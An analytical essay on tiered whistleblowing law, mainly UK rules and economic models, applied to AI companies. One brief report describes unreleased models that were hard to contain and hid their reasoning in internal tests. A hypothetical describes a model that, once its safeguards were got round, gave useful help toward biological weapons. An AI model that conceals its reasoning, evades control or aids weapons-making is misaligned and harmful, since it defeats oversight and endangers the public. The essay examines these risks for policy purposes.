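# Tiered whistleblowing rules and whether they keep sensitive AI information out of public view

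## What tiered whistleblowing rules are and what counts as a leak

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it through work. Many countries forbid employers to punish people for it, and several of them have tiered rules. Under these rules, a worker who tells the employer or a regulator is protected fairly easily, while a worker who tells the press must meet stricter conditions or gets no protection at all. Defenders of tiered rules expect them to keep sensitive information out of public view without covering up the problem. This matters a good deal for companies that build advanced AI, because evidence that a model is dangerous can cause harm if it is made public.

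LawAI, a legal think tank, gives an example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, its guide for lawmakers. Testers inside an AI company find that a model, with a little work to get round its safeguards, will give very useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company decides to release the model anyway, and one of the testers wants the government to know. The best proof would presumably be the test record, which includes the prompts that worked and the model's answers. That record would convince a journalist, but someone who wanted to make the weapon could also use it as instructions. LawAI therefore warns that a law protecting every disclosure about the most capable models could create risks if it covered publishing details that help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. Staying silent wouldn't protect anyone either, because the company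 is releasing the model regardless.

### Whistleblowing, protection and retaliation

Researchers mostly use a definition that Janet Near and Marcia Miceli wrote in 1985. It defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act on them (quoted in Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove, 2026, *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life*). The definition does not mention the press. It is wider than everyday usage because it includes an engineer who takes a concern to a manager.

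The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), a recommendation to the human rights body's then 47 member states, covers a broader range of subject matter. It applies to anyone who, through a work-based relationship, reports or discloses information on "a threat or harm to the public interest". The broader wording is useful for AI because a company can release a hazardous model without breaking any law.

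A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the worker. The term comes from the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which sets two tests. First, the worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Second, the worker must disclose it to a recipient the Act recognises and meet the conditions attached to that recipient. So a worker can be protected for sending a document to a regulator but not for posting the same document on social media for the same reason.

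"Disclosure" has more than one meaning. In British law, it means telling anyone, including the employer. The Council of Europe uses it only for making information public and calls everything else a "report". The term "public disclosure" avoids this ambiguity because it refers only to giving information to the press, posting it on social media or otherwise telling the public.

Whistleblowing rules protect workers against retaliation. The Council of Europe's list of examples includes dismissal, suspension, demotion, lost promotions, punitive transfers, pay cuts and harassment. Lewis and colleagues add that retaliation can be subtle or come late. A worker will have more trouble linking a stalled career to a report made two years earlier than linking a dismissal to a report made the day before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protections are generally stronger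 for public-sector staff, although private companies build most of the large general-purpose models.

### The three tiers

The standard account of tiered rules comes from Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics. According to the University of Greenwich's *Three-tiered whistle-blower protection*, Vandekerckhove began it in a 2006 doctoral thesis and developed it in a 2010 chapter that compared European laws. The document gives the model a great deal of credit for later European law, but that should be discounted somewhat because Greenwich wrote it to demonstrate the influence of its own research. The British Act had set different conditions for different recipients eight years before the thesis. Vandekerckhove added a general description of the pattern, a reason for it, and a way to assess other countries' laws. In the 2010 comparison, Britain and Romania were the only EU countries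 that protected workers who went to the media.

The reasoning is clearest in Vandekerckhove and James (2013), in *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework*, which Vandekerckhove wrote with Cathy James, then head of the British whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work. A tier is a class of recipient:

- **The employer.** The worker uses an internal channel, such as a manager, a compliance office or the board, and the information does not leave the organisation.
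- **The regulator.** The worker uses a regulatory channel to a public authority, which acts on society's behalf. The information has left the organisation but need not reach the public.
- **The public.** The worker tells society as directly as possible, usually through the media.

Escalation means taking a concern to a wider audience after a narrower one has failed to act. Vandekerckhove and James describe each outer tier as a check on the one inside it. The regulator steps in when an organisation cannot or will not correct its own wrongdoing, and the public monitors the regulator. On this view, an organisation owes the public an account of how it treats concerns and the people who raise them, but not of everything it does.

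The tiered model depends on a public fallback, a rule that protects public disclosure once the inner tiers have failed or would be useless. Without this rule, nobody would be left to notice if a regulator failed to act.

Laws differ in how strictly they require workers to follow the order of channels. The Council of Europe does not rank the channels, reasoning that the best one depends on the circumstances, but it allows a court to take into account that a worker went public without trying the employer's system. British law sets stricter conditions for disclosures to wider audiences. European Union law generally expects workers to go to a regulator before going public, and some American rules for classified information do not protect public disclosure.

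### The claim that good inner tiers mean fewer public disclosures

During the 1990s, policy makers in several countries settled on internal reporting to reconcile an organisation's interests with the public's. Employers could fix problems without a scandal, and workers could be protected from reprisals. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (Lewis and Vandekerckhove, 2011) traces this consensus and the American research by Miceli, Near and Terry Dworkin that supported it. The research found that, in the great majority of cases, people who reported outside their organisation had first raised the matter inside, and that they were likely to go to the media if they were ignored or treated harshly. This suggests that fewer people will go public if the internal tiers work.

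Testing this claim requires a definition of "work". Vandekerckhove and James offer a good one, in which whistleblowing succeeds when managers respond to the substance of the concern and the person who raised it comes to no harm. A hotline that exists only in the staff handbook would meet neither condition, so its failure to prevent a public disclosure would be little evidence against the claim.

Most people who reported outside their organization had tried reporting internally first, but this does not show how many would have stopped there if someone had listened. The Council of Europe also observes that the vast majority of whistleblowers report internally first whatever the law provides. If so, a legal requirement to start with the employer mostly requires what people would do anyway, and any effect on public disclosure has to come from what happens after that first report.

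### How many disclosures, and how much they give away

People discussing tiered whistleblowing rules tend to conflate the number of public disclosures with the amount of harmful detail in them.

An Axios article from November 2026 shows how far apart they can be. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Their warnings were grave but general: unreleased models had become hard to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning. Nobody could build a weapon or steal a model with that. By a count of people talking, it was a very large breach of confidence. By a measure of dangerous content it was a small one. (It was also a single article, so even the count depends on whether one is counting sources or stories.)

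Suppose a company has twenty employees who would give the press a vague warning and one who would post the whole test record. If a new internal channel satisfies only the twenty, public disclosures fall by 95 per cent, but the harm from publication hardly changes because the full test record is still posted. A company worried about its reputation might be pleased with that result, but it should not reassure someone worried about biological weapons.

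Rules can directly limit what information a worker discloses. The Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations and academic centres drafted in 2013 for national security information, would protect a public disclosure only if it met several conditions. One is that the worker released no more than was reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. The Council of Europe, which reproduces the principles, similarly says that its own recommendation lets workers report openly but gives them no right to release confidential information unrelated to the threat. Giving a convincing warning within such a limit is a separate practical problem.

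### Which leaks a whistleblowing rule could affect

A leak, in the broad sense, is any unauthorised release of confidential information to the public, whatever the motive. An employee who gives a newspaper internal proof of a concealed danger is both whistleblowing and leaking. A whistleblower who reports confidentially to a regulator is not leaking, and some leaks, such as stolen code posted on a criminal forum, are not whistleblowing.

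Whistleblowing rules don't affect most of the other ways secrets get out. Officials sometimes give reporters secrets to test reactions to a plan or to weaken a rival. They have no complaint for anyone to investigate, so a better complaints procedure gives them no reason to stop. It also doesn't prevent accidents, such as a misaddressed email or a folder left open to the internet.

Thieves want the secret itself, and their obstacles are security and criminal law. A whistleblowing rule would help them only if lawmakers drafted it badly. LawAI points out that if the law protected all employee disclosures about the most capable models, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) simply by hiring someone with access to them.

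An insider can resign publicly and warn a large audience without leaking anything. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on the social platform X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. They were warnings and opinions, and the article mentions no confidential document or test result among them, so by its account there was no leak. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, leaving an organisation, from voice, speaking up about its faults; Coxon did both. A better internal channel might keep some people like him from leaving, but it probably wouldn't have worked here, because his complaint was about a race between companies, which no single company's reporting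 office could have stopped.

People sometimes dispute whether a release was unauthorised at all. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers replied that they had never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator, an independent body that a developer lets examine its models or incidents under confidentiality terms. The case comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers speak out and plainly take the researchers' side. Even so, the dispute they describe is about sharing information with evaluators, and calling it a leak to the public would prejudge it and probably misdescribe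 it.

The remaining releases are the ones a whistleblowing rule might change. They come from people who want a danger dealt with and go public to make that happen, some of them anonymously. Lewis and Vandekerckhove, writing after the WikiLeaks disclosures, noted that many people had realised that, where the law gives whistleblowers no protection, leaking anonymously may be wiser than using official channels. A rule that makes official channels safer weakens that reason for leaking.

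### Silence also keeps information in

Jane Olsen combined studies from several countries and many organisations and found that only about half of those who had observed or experienced wrongdoing reported it, according to Lewis and colleagues. In Norway, the share who report has barely changed in ten years. Fear is one reason people don't report. The Council of Europe also lists the belief that nothing will happen and not knowing whom to tell.

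This makes a low leak count very hard to interpret. In Australian research that Vandekerckhove and James cite, 90 per cent of whistleblowers stayed inside the organisation, 7 per cent went outside after trying inside, and 3 per cent went straight outside. If 100 workers had each seen something wrong and half spoke up, that split would mean five concerns got out, and fewer reached the public because some would go to regulators. If the employer then frightened workers until only a quarter spoke up, the count would halve to two or three, even though the organisation had become more dangerous.

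The calculation can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose 80 of the 100 speak because they trust a new channel, and only 7 per cent of those go outside. Between five and six concerns now get out, slightly more than at the start, so the channel looks like a failure if judged by leaks alone, even though about 74 concerns stay inside, up from 45. The percentages in these variations are invented, but whatever the figures, the number of concerns that leave an organisation depends on how many people speak as well as on where they go.

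Studies of whistleblowers alone cannot fill this gap, because they include only people who spoke up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and recommend, among other things, anonymous reporting and advice for people who are still deciding whether to report. Those measures are meant to help people who have not reported, but a sample of whistleblowers leaves those people out. To learn whether a reporting channel works or staff are too afraid to use it, someone would need to ask staff in general what they had seen and whether they had told anyone, then compare the answers with the reports the employer received.

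The Council of Europe records that several countries passed their whistleblowing laws after disasters in which people died or lost their livelihoods, and that staff were later found to have known of the problem beforehand. Some employees had been too afraid to say anything, or had not known whom to approach outside the workplace. Others had spoken up early enough to prevent the damage, but their employers had ignored them.

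## Why a good reporting channel might reduce public disclosure, or fail to

*Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations*, a research summary for policy makers from IZA World of Labor, lists fewer reports to the authorities and fewer media stories among the benefits of internal reporting. It also warns that internal procedures can backfire and discourage people from reporting. The outcome depends on how a new channel changes the choices of people who see something dangerous.

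### The choice a witness makes

Someone who sees a danger at work can stay silent, tell the employer, tell a regulator or tell the public. Suppose the witness cares about two things: the chance that an option gets the danger dealt with, and what it will cost them personally, such as a job. Each option then has a value:

value = (chance of action × how much the witness wants action) − personal cost

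The witness picks the option with the highest value. In this model, staying silent does the witness no harm, and it has a small value because somebody else may act. The table uses invented numbers for two witnesses, one who cares a little about the danger (50 points) and one who cares a lot (300 points).

| Option | Chance of action | Personal cost | Value if the witness cares a little | Value if the witness cares a lot |
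|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5% | 0 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Employer, poor channel | 30% | 20 | −5 | 70 |
| Regulator | 40% | 40 | −20 | 80 |
| Public | 60% | 70 | −40 | 110 |
| Employer, improved channel | 60% | 10 | 20 | 170 |

With the poor channel, the witness who cares a little stays silent and the one who cares a lot goes public. With the improved channel, both go to the employer. The improvement diverts the second witness from going public, which immediately reduces public disclosure. It also activates the first, who would otherwise have said nothing, and what happens after that extra internal report depends on the employer.

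The chances in the table are the witness's own estimates, so even a channel that works well won't change the witness's decision if nobody trusts it. Reformers can also improve one column and neglect the other. Beri and Baker recommend measures for an AI whistleblower office that address both. Legal protection and anonymity reduce the personal harm from reporting, financial rewards offset it, and adequate staff and funding raise the chance of action.

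People often make this choice more than once. The University of Greenwich describes whistleblowing as a long process in which people try repeatedly to raise a concern. After an employer ignores a report, the witness will probably see almost no chance that the same channel will lead to action. Going public may also seem less risky by then, because someone whose employer has already demoted them has less to lose. Some people whose reports are ignored will therefore escalate.

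The remaining effect is deterrence. Managers may decide not to create a danger if they expect staff to report it and somebody to act on the report, which would leave staff with less to disclose.

It is hard to tell from outside whether an internal reporting channel diverts complaints that would have gone elsewhere or deters wrongdoing. The anti-corruption centre U4 cites research by Stubben and Welch (2020) in which companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and fewer, smaller government fines. Staff may have complained to the company instead of the authorities, or the companies may have broken fewer rules. Good management may also lead to both more reports and fewer fines.

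### Counting public disclosures

The number of public disclosures is the sum of those made directly and those that began as internal reports:

public disclosures = direct disclosures + (internal reports × share unanswered × share of those escalated to the public)

Suppose 1,000 people have each witnessed a danger. Before a reform, 400 report internally, and 200 of them get no answer. Of those 200, 8 (4 per cent) then go public. Another 6 people go straight to the public, which makes 14 public disclosures in total. The table compares this with three ways the reform could turn out. All figures are illustrative.

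| | Internal reports | Unanswered | Escalated (4%) | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 400 | 200 (half) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| After reform, a quarter unanswered | 600 | 150 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After reform, half unanswered | 600 | 300 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| After reform, still only 200 answered | 600 | 400 (two thirds) | 16 | 2 | 18 |

If the employer answers three quarters of reports, the total falls from 14 to 8. If it still answers half, the shift to internal reporting prevents four direct disclosures, but the extra internal reports lead to four more escalated ones, so the total stays at 14. Even then, the employer would answer 300 reports instead of 200, which improves safety.

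The last row should worry an employer most. A campaign that encourages staff to speak up, without more investigators to handle the reports, could raise public disclosures to 18. The extra reports may also be weaker on average. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found in a laboratory experiment on corporate fraud that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but that meritless claims reduced prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which limited the gain in deterrence. An internal investigations team could have the same problem.

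The table probably overstates the danger from activation, because it applies the same 4 per cent to everyone. People who needed a safer channel before they would speak are presumably less willing than others to call a journalist. If none of the 200 new reporters went public, there would be 10 public disclosures with half of reports unanswered, not 14. The table also leaves out deterrence. If the reform prevented a fifth of the dangers, and everything else matched the version with a quarter of reports unanswered, there would be 800 witnesses and between six and seven public disclosures.

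People who go first to a regulator would need a similar calculation of their own, because regulators leave reports unanswered too.

### Why better protection may not bring answers

Legal protection makes reporting safer, but it does not make an employer act on the report. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) uses a formal model to explain why Britain's health service has kept ignoring warnings through roughly thirty years of inquiries and reforms. The model has a whistleblower, a hospital trust's managers, and the whistleblower's colleagues.

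Managers in the model are more likely to accept a report when colleagues back it up. But colleagues who give evidence invite questions about their own conduct, and where the problem is widespread, most have something to fear from those questions. They stay silent even if they believe the report. Protecting the whistleblower doesn't reduce this risk to colleagues, so it can produce more reports without raising the share that managers accept.

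Tougher penalties for managers have a different weakness, which is that they have little effect while exposure remains unlikely. In Ercole's model, managers weigh the cost of investigating a report against factors that include the penalty for ignoring it multiplied by the chance of exposure. A £10 million penalty with a 1 per cent chance of exposure therefore counts for only £100,000, and for less if exposure would come years later, when the managers may have moved on.

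One of Ercole's examples is the Countess of Chester Hospital, where consultants raised the alarm internally about a high death rate among newborns. Executives sent them to mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologise to her in writing, so using the internal channel left the consultants in a worse position.

Ercole presents a theory and does not test it on data. Colleagues may matter less where documents can prove a report without a supporting witness, as an AI company's test record might. The point about exposure applies more widely. Ercole would raise the chance of exposure by making each hospital trust publish the outcomes of its reports. The whistleblower in the model can only report internally or stay silent, so Ercole does not consider what would happen if that person could credibly threaten to report externally.

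### How an outside threat can make internal reporting work

Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, does include that threat. An employee learns that a company may be about to commit a crime and decides whether to tell its compliance department. Iwasaki assumes that the department is honest and makes the crime less profitable. The company then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, the employee can report it to a regulator for a reward, and the company pays a penalty. The company commits the crime when

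benefit from the crime ≥ chance of an outside report × penalty

In the model, nobody reports outside without a reward, so the company commits the crime whatever the compliance department does. The employee expects this and doesn't report internally. A moderate reward makes an outside report likely enough that the company might back down, so telling the compliance department becomes worthwhile. A very large reward discourages internal reporting, because the employee would lose too much money by preventing the crime.

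In one numerical example, the chance of an internal report peaks at 21 per cent when the reward is 10 units. The best reward for society is higher, at 13 units, because the stronger threat of outside reporting prevents more crime than the lost internal reports would have.

Internal reporting collapses at a reward of zero only under the assumption that nobody but whistleblowers ever exposes the crime. When Iwasaki adds ordinary policing, some employees report internally even without a reward. A bigger difference from public disclosure is that the employee in the model goes outside only for the reward, whereas many people who go to the press want to stop the harm and expect no payment. The warning about very large rewards therefore has little relevance to the press. The argument for an outside threat is more relevant, since an employer that expects an ignored report to end up in a newspaper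 has a reason to answer it. Security researchers apply similar pressure when they give a software maker a deadline before publishing a flaw.

The threat of whistleblowing may deter misconduct even if people rarely carry it out. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, models American courts, where a judge who dissents can alert a higher court to a bad ruling. If the other judges fear this enough to rule properly, nobody needs to dissent. But when dissents become too common, each one is a weaker signal of how serious the case is, so the higher court reviews fewer of them and the lower court complies less. The model covers courts rather than companies, but journalists and regulators also have limited time, and a constant stream of minor complaints could make them slower to notice a serious one.

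Letting workers go public as a fallback exposes employers and regulators to the threat of public disclosure if they fail to act. The whistleblowing researcher A. J. Brown proposed a version of this in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca. Brown's version gives employers and regulators a reasonable time to respond, and also covers workers who had no safe way to tell either of them.

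Such a rule makes escalation safer for people whose reports have gone unanswered, so it will probably increase the share who escalate. It reduces public disclosure only if employers respond by answering more reports. If it doubled the escalation rate in the successful version of the reform from 4 to 8 per cent, the employer would have to halve the share of unanswered reports, from a quarter to an eighth, just to keep the total at 8 disclosures.

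### How the same threat can lead managers to tell staff less

Employers can respond in a less helpful way. Staff can only disclose what they know, and managers control much of what they know.

Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024) study this in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, using a model of a manager, an employee and an investor. The manager, whose pay rises with the share price, puts some of the firm's cash into a project and diverts the rest for private benefit, then learns how much cash the project will bring in. A compulsory public statement gives everyone a rough idea of that amount. The manager also sends the employee a private message about it and can exaggerate, though exaggerating lowers the manager's payoff.

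The employee uses the statement and the message to choose an action, and the firm gains more the better that action fits the project's true state. The employee can also leak an imprecise version of the message to investors. A bounty rewards the effort put into making the leak more precise. The manager's best message turns out to be

message = true figure + (weight investors give the leak ÷ difficulty of exaggerating) × a factor only the manager knows

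With no bounty, leaks contain no useful information, investors ignore them, and the manager tells the truth. As the bounty rises, leaks become more precise, investors rely on them more, and the manager gains more by exaggerating. The employee knows that the manager's message is exaggerated but not by how much, so the employee cannot simply correct for it and makes worse decisions.

In the model, a higher bounty still leads the manager to divert less cash in every case, because the share price responds more closely to how the project is really doing. The firm's value keeps rising with the bounty if the firm has little need for well-informed employees, but rises and then falls if it needs them a lot. More precise compulsory statements avoid this trade-off because they make investors less dependent on the leak. The broad results also hold when the manager can distort the public statement.

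These results apply only loosely to a worker who warns the press about a danger. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a manager exaggerates good news to lift a share price, and the only punishment for being found out comes through the market. The employee has no internal channel or regulator to turn to and is paid for leaking. In both cases, though, managers have a reason to distort what they tell staff if outsiders may hear it.

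There is little evidence on how often this happens. Banerjee and colleagues cite, as preliminary evidence, a 2010 study by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal that found companies that faced whistleblowing allegations were more likely to have unclear internal communication. But poor communication could just as easily result from whistleblowing as cause it.

A manager can also withhold information altogether. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng modelled a manager who finds a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it outside. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* reports that when rewards for outside reports are too large, the manager keeps quiet, and both repairs and reports decline. This result is also theoretical. Zheng illustrates the harm secrecy can do with the blood-testing company Theranos, whose founder controlled information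 so tightly that employees had difficulty seeing how badly its devices worked.

If managers in the earlier example let 500 people learn of a danger instead of 1,000, and the rates stayed as they were after the successful reform, public disclosures would fall from 8 to 4 even though the employer had fixed nothing. An AI company has good reason to limit who can read a test record that would help someone build a weapon. But it could tell many more of its staff that the model had failed the test without showing them the prompts and answers.

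## The British rule: stricter conditions the wider the audience

British law protects some workers who go public after their employer has ignored them, but on much stricter terms than workers who raise concerns internally. Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act in July 1998, and its main provisions took effect a year later. *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998* (2025), a letter from Protect, the charity formerly called Public Concern at Work, recalls that in the preceding decade staff had been afraid to raise safety concerns before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry sank, the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and trains collided at Clapham. The Act added Part IVA to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which is why its sections have numbers such as 43B.

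In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a London AI company discovers that any of 300 employees can copy the weights of its best model to a laptop, and that no system records who does. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, and the company's tests suggest that the model would then give useful help to someone making a biological weapon.

### What the engineer can report

Whoever the engineer tells, the disclosure must qualify under section 43B. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger and, since 2013, that the disclosure is in the public interest. The public interest test is not very hard to meet. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that an estate agency manager could meet it by complaining about accounts that reduced the commission of about 100 colleagues. Weak protection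 for a dangerous model could affect far more people.

Fitting the problem into a listed category is harder. Britain has no dedicated AI law that requires a company to guard its weights, so the engineer would need to point to some other legal obligation, perhaps a contract that promises customers secure systems. Alternatively, the engineer could report a danger to someone's health or safety, which can be past, present or "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" required the worker to believe that the failure would probably happen, not just that it could. A theft of the weights may be far from probable. The engineer could answer that the weakness already endangers people, much as a broken fire alarm does before there is a fire. A tribunal might well accept this, but the engineer couldn't be sure in advance.

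The Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that an engineer's mistaken belief can qualify if it is reasonable. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the same court held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to tend to show the failure. "Our security is a disgrace" would probably fail this test, but a disclosure that gave the number of staff with access and described the missing record of copying would probably pass. A statement vague enough to be harmless may therefore be too vague to qualify, which makes it hard to warn the public safely.

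Section 43B(3) removes protection if the worker commits a crime by making the disclosure, no matter who receives it or how serious the danger is. For example, if the company did classified work for the government, the Official Secrets Act could make some disclosures criminal.

### How the conditions build up

The main conditions for each recipient are as follows.

| Condition | Employer (43C) | Prescribed person (43F) | Anyone else (43G) | Anyone else, exceptionally serious failure (43H) |
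|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure qualifies under 43B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker reasonably believes the matter is within the recipient's remit | No | Yes | No | No |
| Worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker is not acting for personal gain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worker has reported before, or has an accepted reason for not doing so | No | No | Yes | No |
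| Disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The original Act also required good faith for the disclosures in every column. Parliament removed that condition in 2013, as the amended text of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* shows. A worker with a grudge can now be protected, although a tribunal may cut the compensation by up to a quarter for bad faith.

### Telling the employer

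The engineer can tell a manager about the weights in full technical detail without meeting any condition beyond section 43B. The engineer can also tell another company on the same terms if that company is responsible for the fault, such as a cloud provider that stores the weights. If the employer authorises a procedure for reporting to an outsider, a report made that way counts as a report to the employer. An AI company could therefore let staff take security concerns to an outside evaluator under the least strict legal conditions, without new legislation. Section 43D also lets the engineer tell a lawyer everything while getting legal advice, with no further condition.

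Gathering proof of a problem is riskier than reporting it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's computer network was insecure broke into it to prove the point, then told the head. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for the disclosure, and that the Act protected only the disclosure. An engineer who copied a model's weights home to show how easily they could be stolen would probably lose for the same reason.

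### Telling a prescribed person

Prescribed persons are the regulators and other bodies that the government has named to receive disclosures, each on particular subjects. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that it concerns a subject the body covers. The engineer would still be protected after an honest and reasonable mistake about which subjects the body covers.

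No body on the list has AI safety as its subject. The government's guidance page *Whistleblowing*, updated in November 2025, has a heading for "Cyber", but the two bodies under it are the energy regulator Ofgem and the energy secretary. The closest matches elsewhere each cover part of the problem:

- **The Information Commissioner** covers data protection. This would help if the same weakness exposed customers' conversations, but model weights are not obviously personal data.
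- **Ofcom**, the communications regulator, covers online services regulated under the Online Safety Act. That is a law about content and users, and theft from a company's servers is a poor fit.
- **The Health and Safety Executive** covers risks to the public from people's work. Read broadly, this includes a stolen model that helps someone make a weapon, though an agency best known for workplace accidents may not be able to judge how well a company guards its weights.

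The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not on the list of prescribed persons. MPs are on the list, but only for subjects that it also assigns to another body. *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study that the government commissioned from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, reports the same gap for technology as a whole and for retail, construction and manufacturing.

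This gap weakens the tier that is supposed to catch a concern before it reaches the public. A confidential warning from the engineer to the AI Security Institute falls under section 43G or 43H, which also govern disclosures to a newspaper. A tribunal would consider who received the information, and would surely treat a disclosure to the institute more favourably than one to a newspaper. Still, the engineer must meet more conditions to warn the government's own AI specialists than to report a problem with a gas pipe to Ofgem.

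### Telling anyone else

Section 43G covers every other recipient, including the press, social media, customers and campaign groups. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. At least one of these must also be true:

- The worker reasonably believes that the employer will retaliate if the worker reports to the employer or a prescribed person.
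- No prescribed person covers the failure, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer is likely to hide or destroy evidence after an internal report.
- The worker has already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

Suppose the engineer told the head of security in March, heard that a fix would follow the next product launch, and by June has seen no change. The March report satisfies the last of these conditions. The Act sets no waiting period, but the engineer still has to show that a wider disclosure is reasonable.

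Tribunals must consider six matters in particular when judging this. They look at who received the information, how serious the failure is, and whether it is continuing or likely to recur. They also consider whether the disclosure breaks a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else, such as a customer. If the worker had reported before, they consider what the recipient of that earlier report did or should have done about it. If the earlier report went to the employer, they also consider whether the worker followed the employer's procedure.

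The Act has no separate limit on how much detail a worker may release, so the amount would matter only as one of "all the circumstances". If the engineer told a reporter that hundreds of staff could copy the weights and that managers had known for three months, the disclosure might well be reasonable. Posting the server's address and the steps for copying the files would be much harder to defend, since it would invite the theft the engineer was trying to prevent.

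Section 43H removes the need for an earlier report, or an excuse for not making one, when the failure is exceptionally serious. The engineer could argue that being able to easily steal a model that can help with biological weapons meets that standard. But the official guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* confirms that the law does not define "exceptionally serious" and leaves the question to a tribunal or court. As the section is worded, the failure must actually be that serious, and a reasonable belief that it is will not be enough, so an engineer who goes straight to the press bears the risk of being wrong about how dangerous the model is.

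A worker who makes a disclosure for personal gain, such as payment from a newspaper, cannot claim protection under either section. The Act does not count rewards payable under legislation as personal gain.

The same conditions decide whether a confidentiality agreement binds the engineer. Section 43J makes any agreement between worker and employer void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This includes settlements in which a worker promises not to bring a claim. So an AI company cannot use a contract to stop the engineer from reporting the weights internally, or to a regulator under section 43F, but it can still enforce the contract against a post that fails the reasonableness test. The engineer may have to decide whether to speak without knowing whether a tribunal will later find the disclosure protected.

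### What regulators do with the reports they get

The law gives workers a right to report to prescribed persons but does not oblige anyone to investigate their reports. Protect's *Responding to the publication of the government's Employment Rights Bill* criticises this gap and calls for a duty on employers to investigate. Official support for prescribed persons was also slow. In 2015, 17 years after Parliament created the role, the National Audit Office's *The role of prescribed persons* recorded that the responsible department had "begun to provide support" to them.

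A 2015 law introduced annual reports in which prescribed persons state how many disclosures they received and how many they decided to act on. Grant Thornton analysed the reports for the five years to March 2022 and found that the number of concerns had risen since 2018. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96 per cent of the concerns. One body dominated each sector: the tax authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator, respectively. The reports had problems with completeness, accuracy and consistency, and the Pensions Regulator's figures were among the doubtful ones. The reports are therefore a poor guide to the share of disclosures that go unanswered, which is needed to judge whether this tier prevents public disclosures.

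Some bodies now publish more about whistleblowing disclosures. According to Hogan Lovells' *SFO publishes updated annual report on whistleblowing disclosures for 2024–25*, the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex economic crime, gave mostly headline numbers the year before but now explains how it handled disclosures. The number of disclosures fell by about 10 per cent, which could reflect less fraud, less trust in the office or ordinary variation.

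In Grant Thornton's interviews and literature, prescribed persons mostly appeared to have the staff and skills to handle concerns. Their methods varied widely, though, and some could make it easier for an employer to identify the worker. Several whistleblowers were surprised to learn that regulators mostly cannot act on retaliation.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, shows that a well-established regulator can lose whistleblowers' confidence. Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked* reports that in October 2026, after the death of a former Wall Street broker, a group of MPs demanded an independent investigation of how the authority treats whistleblowers. Complainants disrupted the authority's annual meeting the same day. Law360's *FCA Sets Scope Of Review Into Its Treatment Of Whistleblower* reports that the next month the authority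 set the terms of a review into its dealings with a whistleblower who had died, including whether it had followed its own procedures.

### Protection that arrives after the damage

Critics complain that the Act protects people only after they have lost their jobs. No official approves a disclosure in advance or orders the employer to leave the worker alone. If the London company dismisses the engineer, the engineer has to bring a claim in an employment tribunal and argue about truth, motive and reasonableness.

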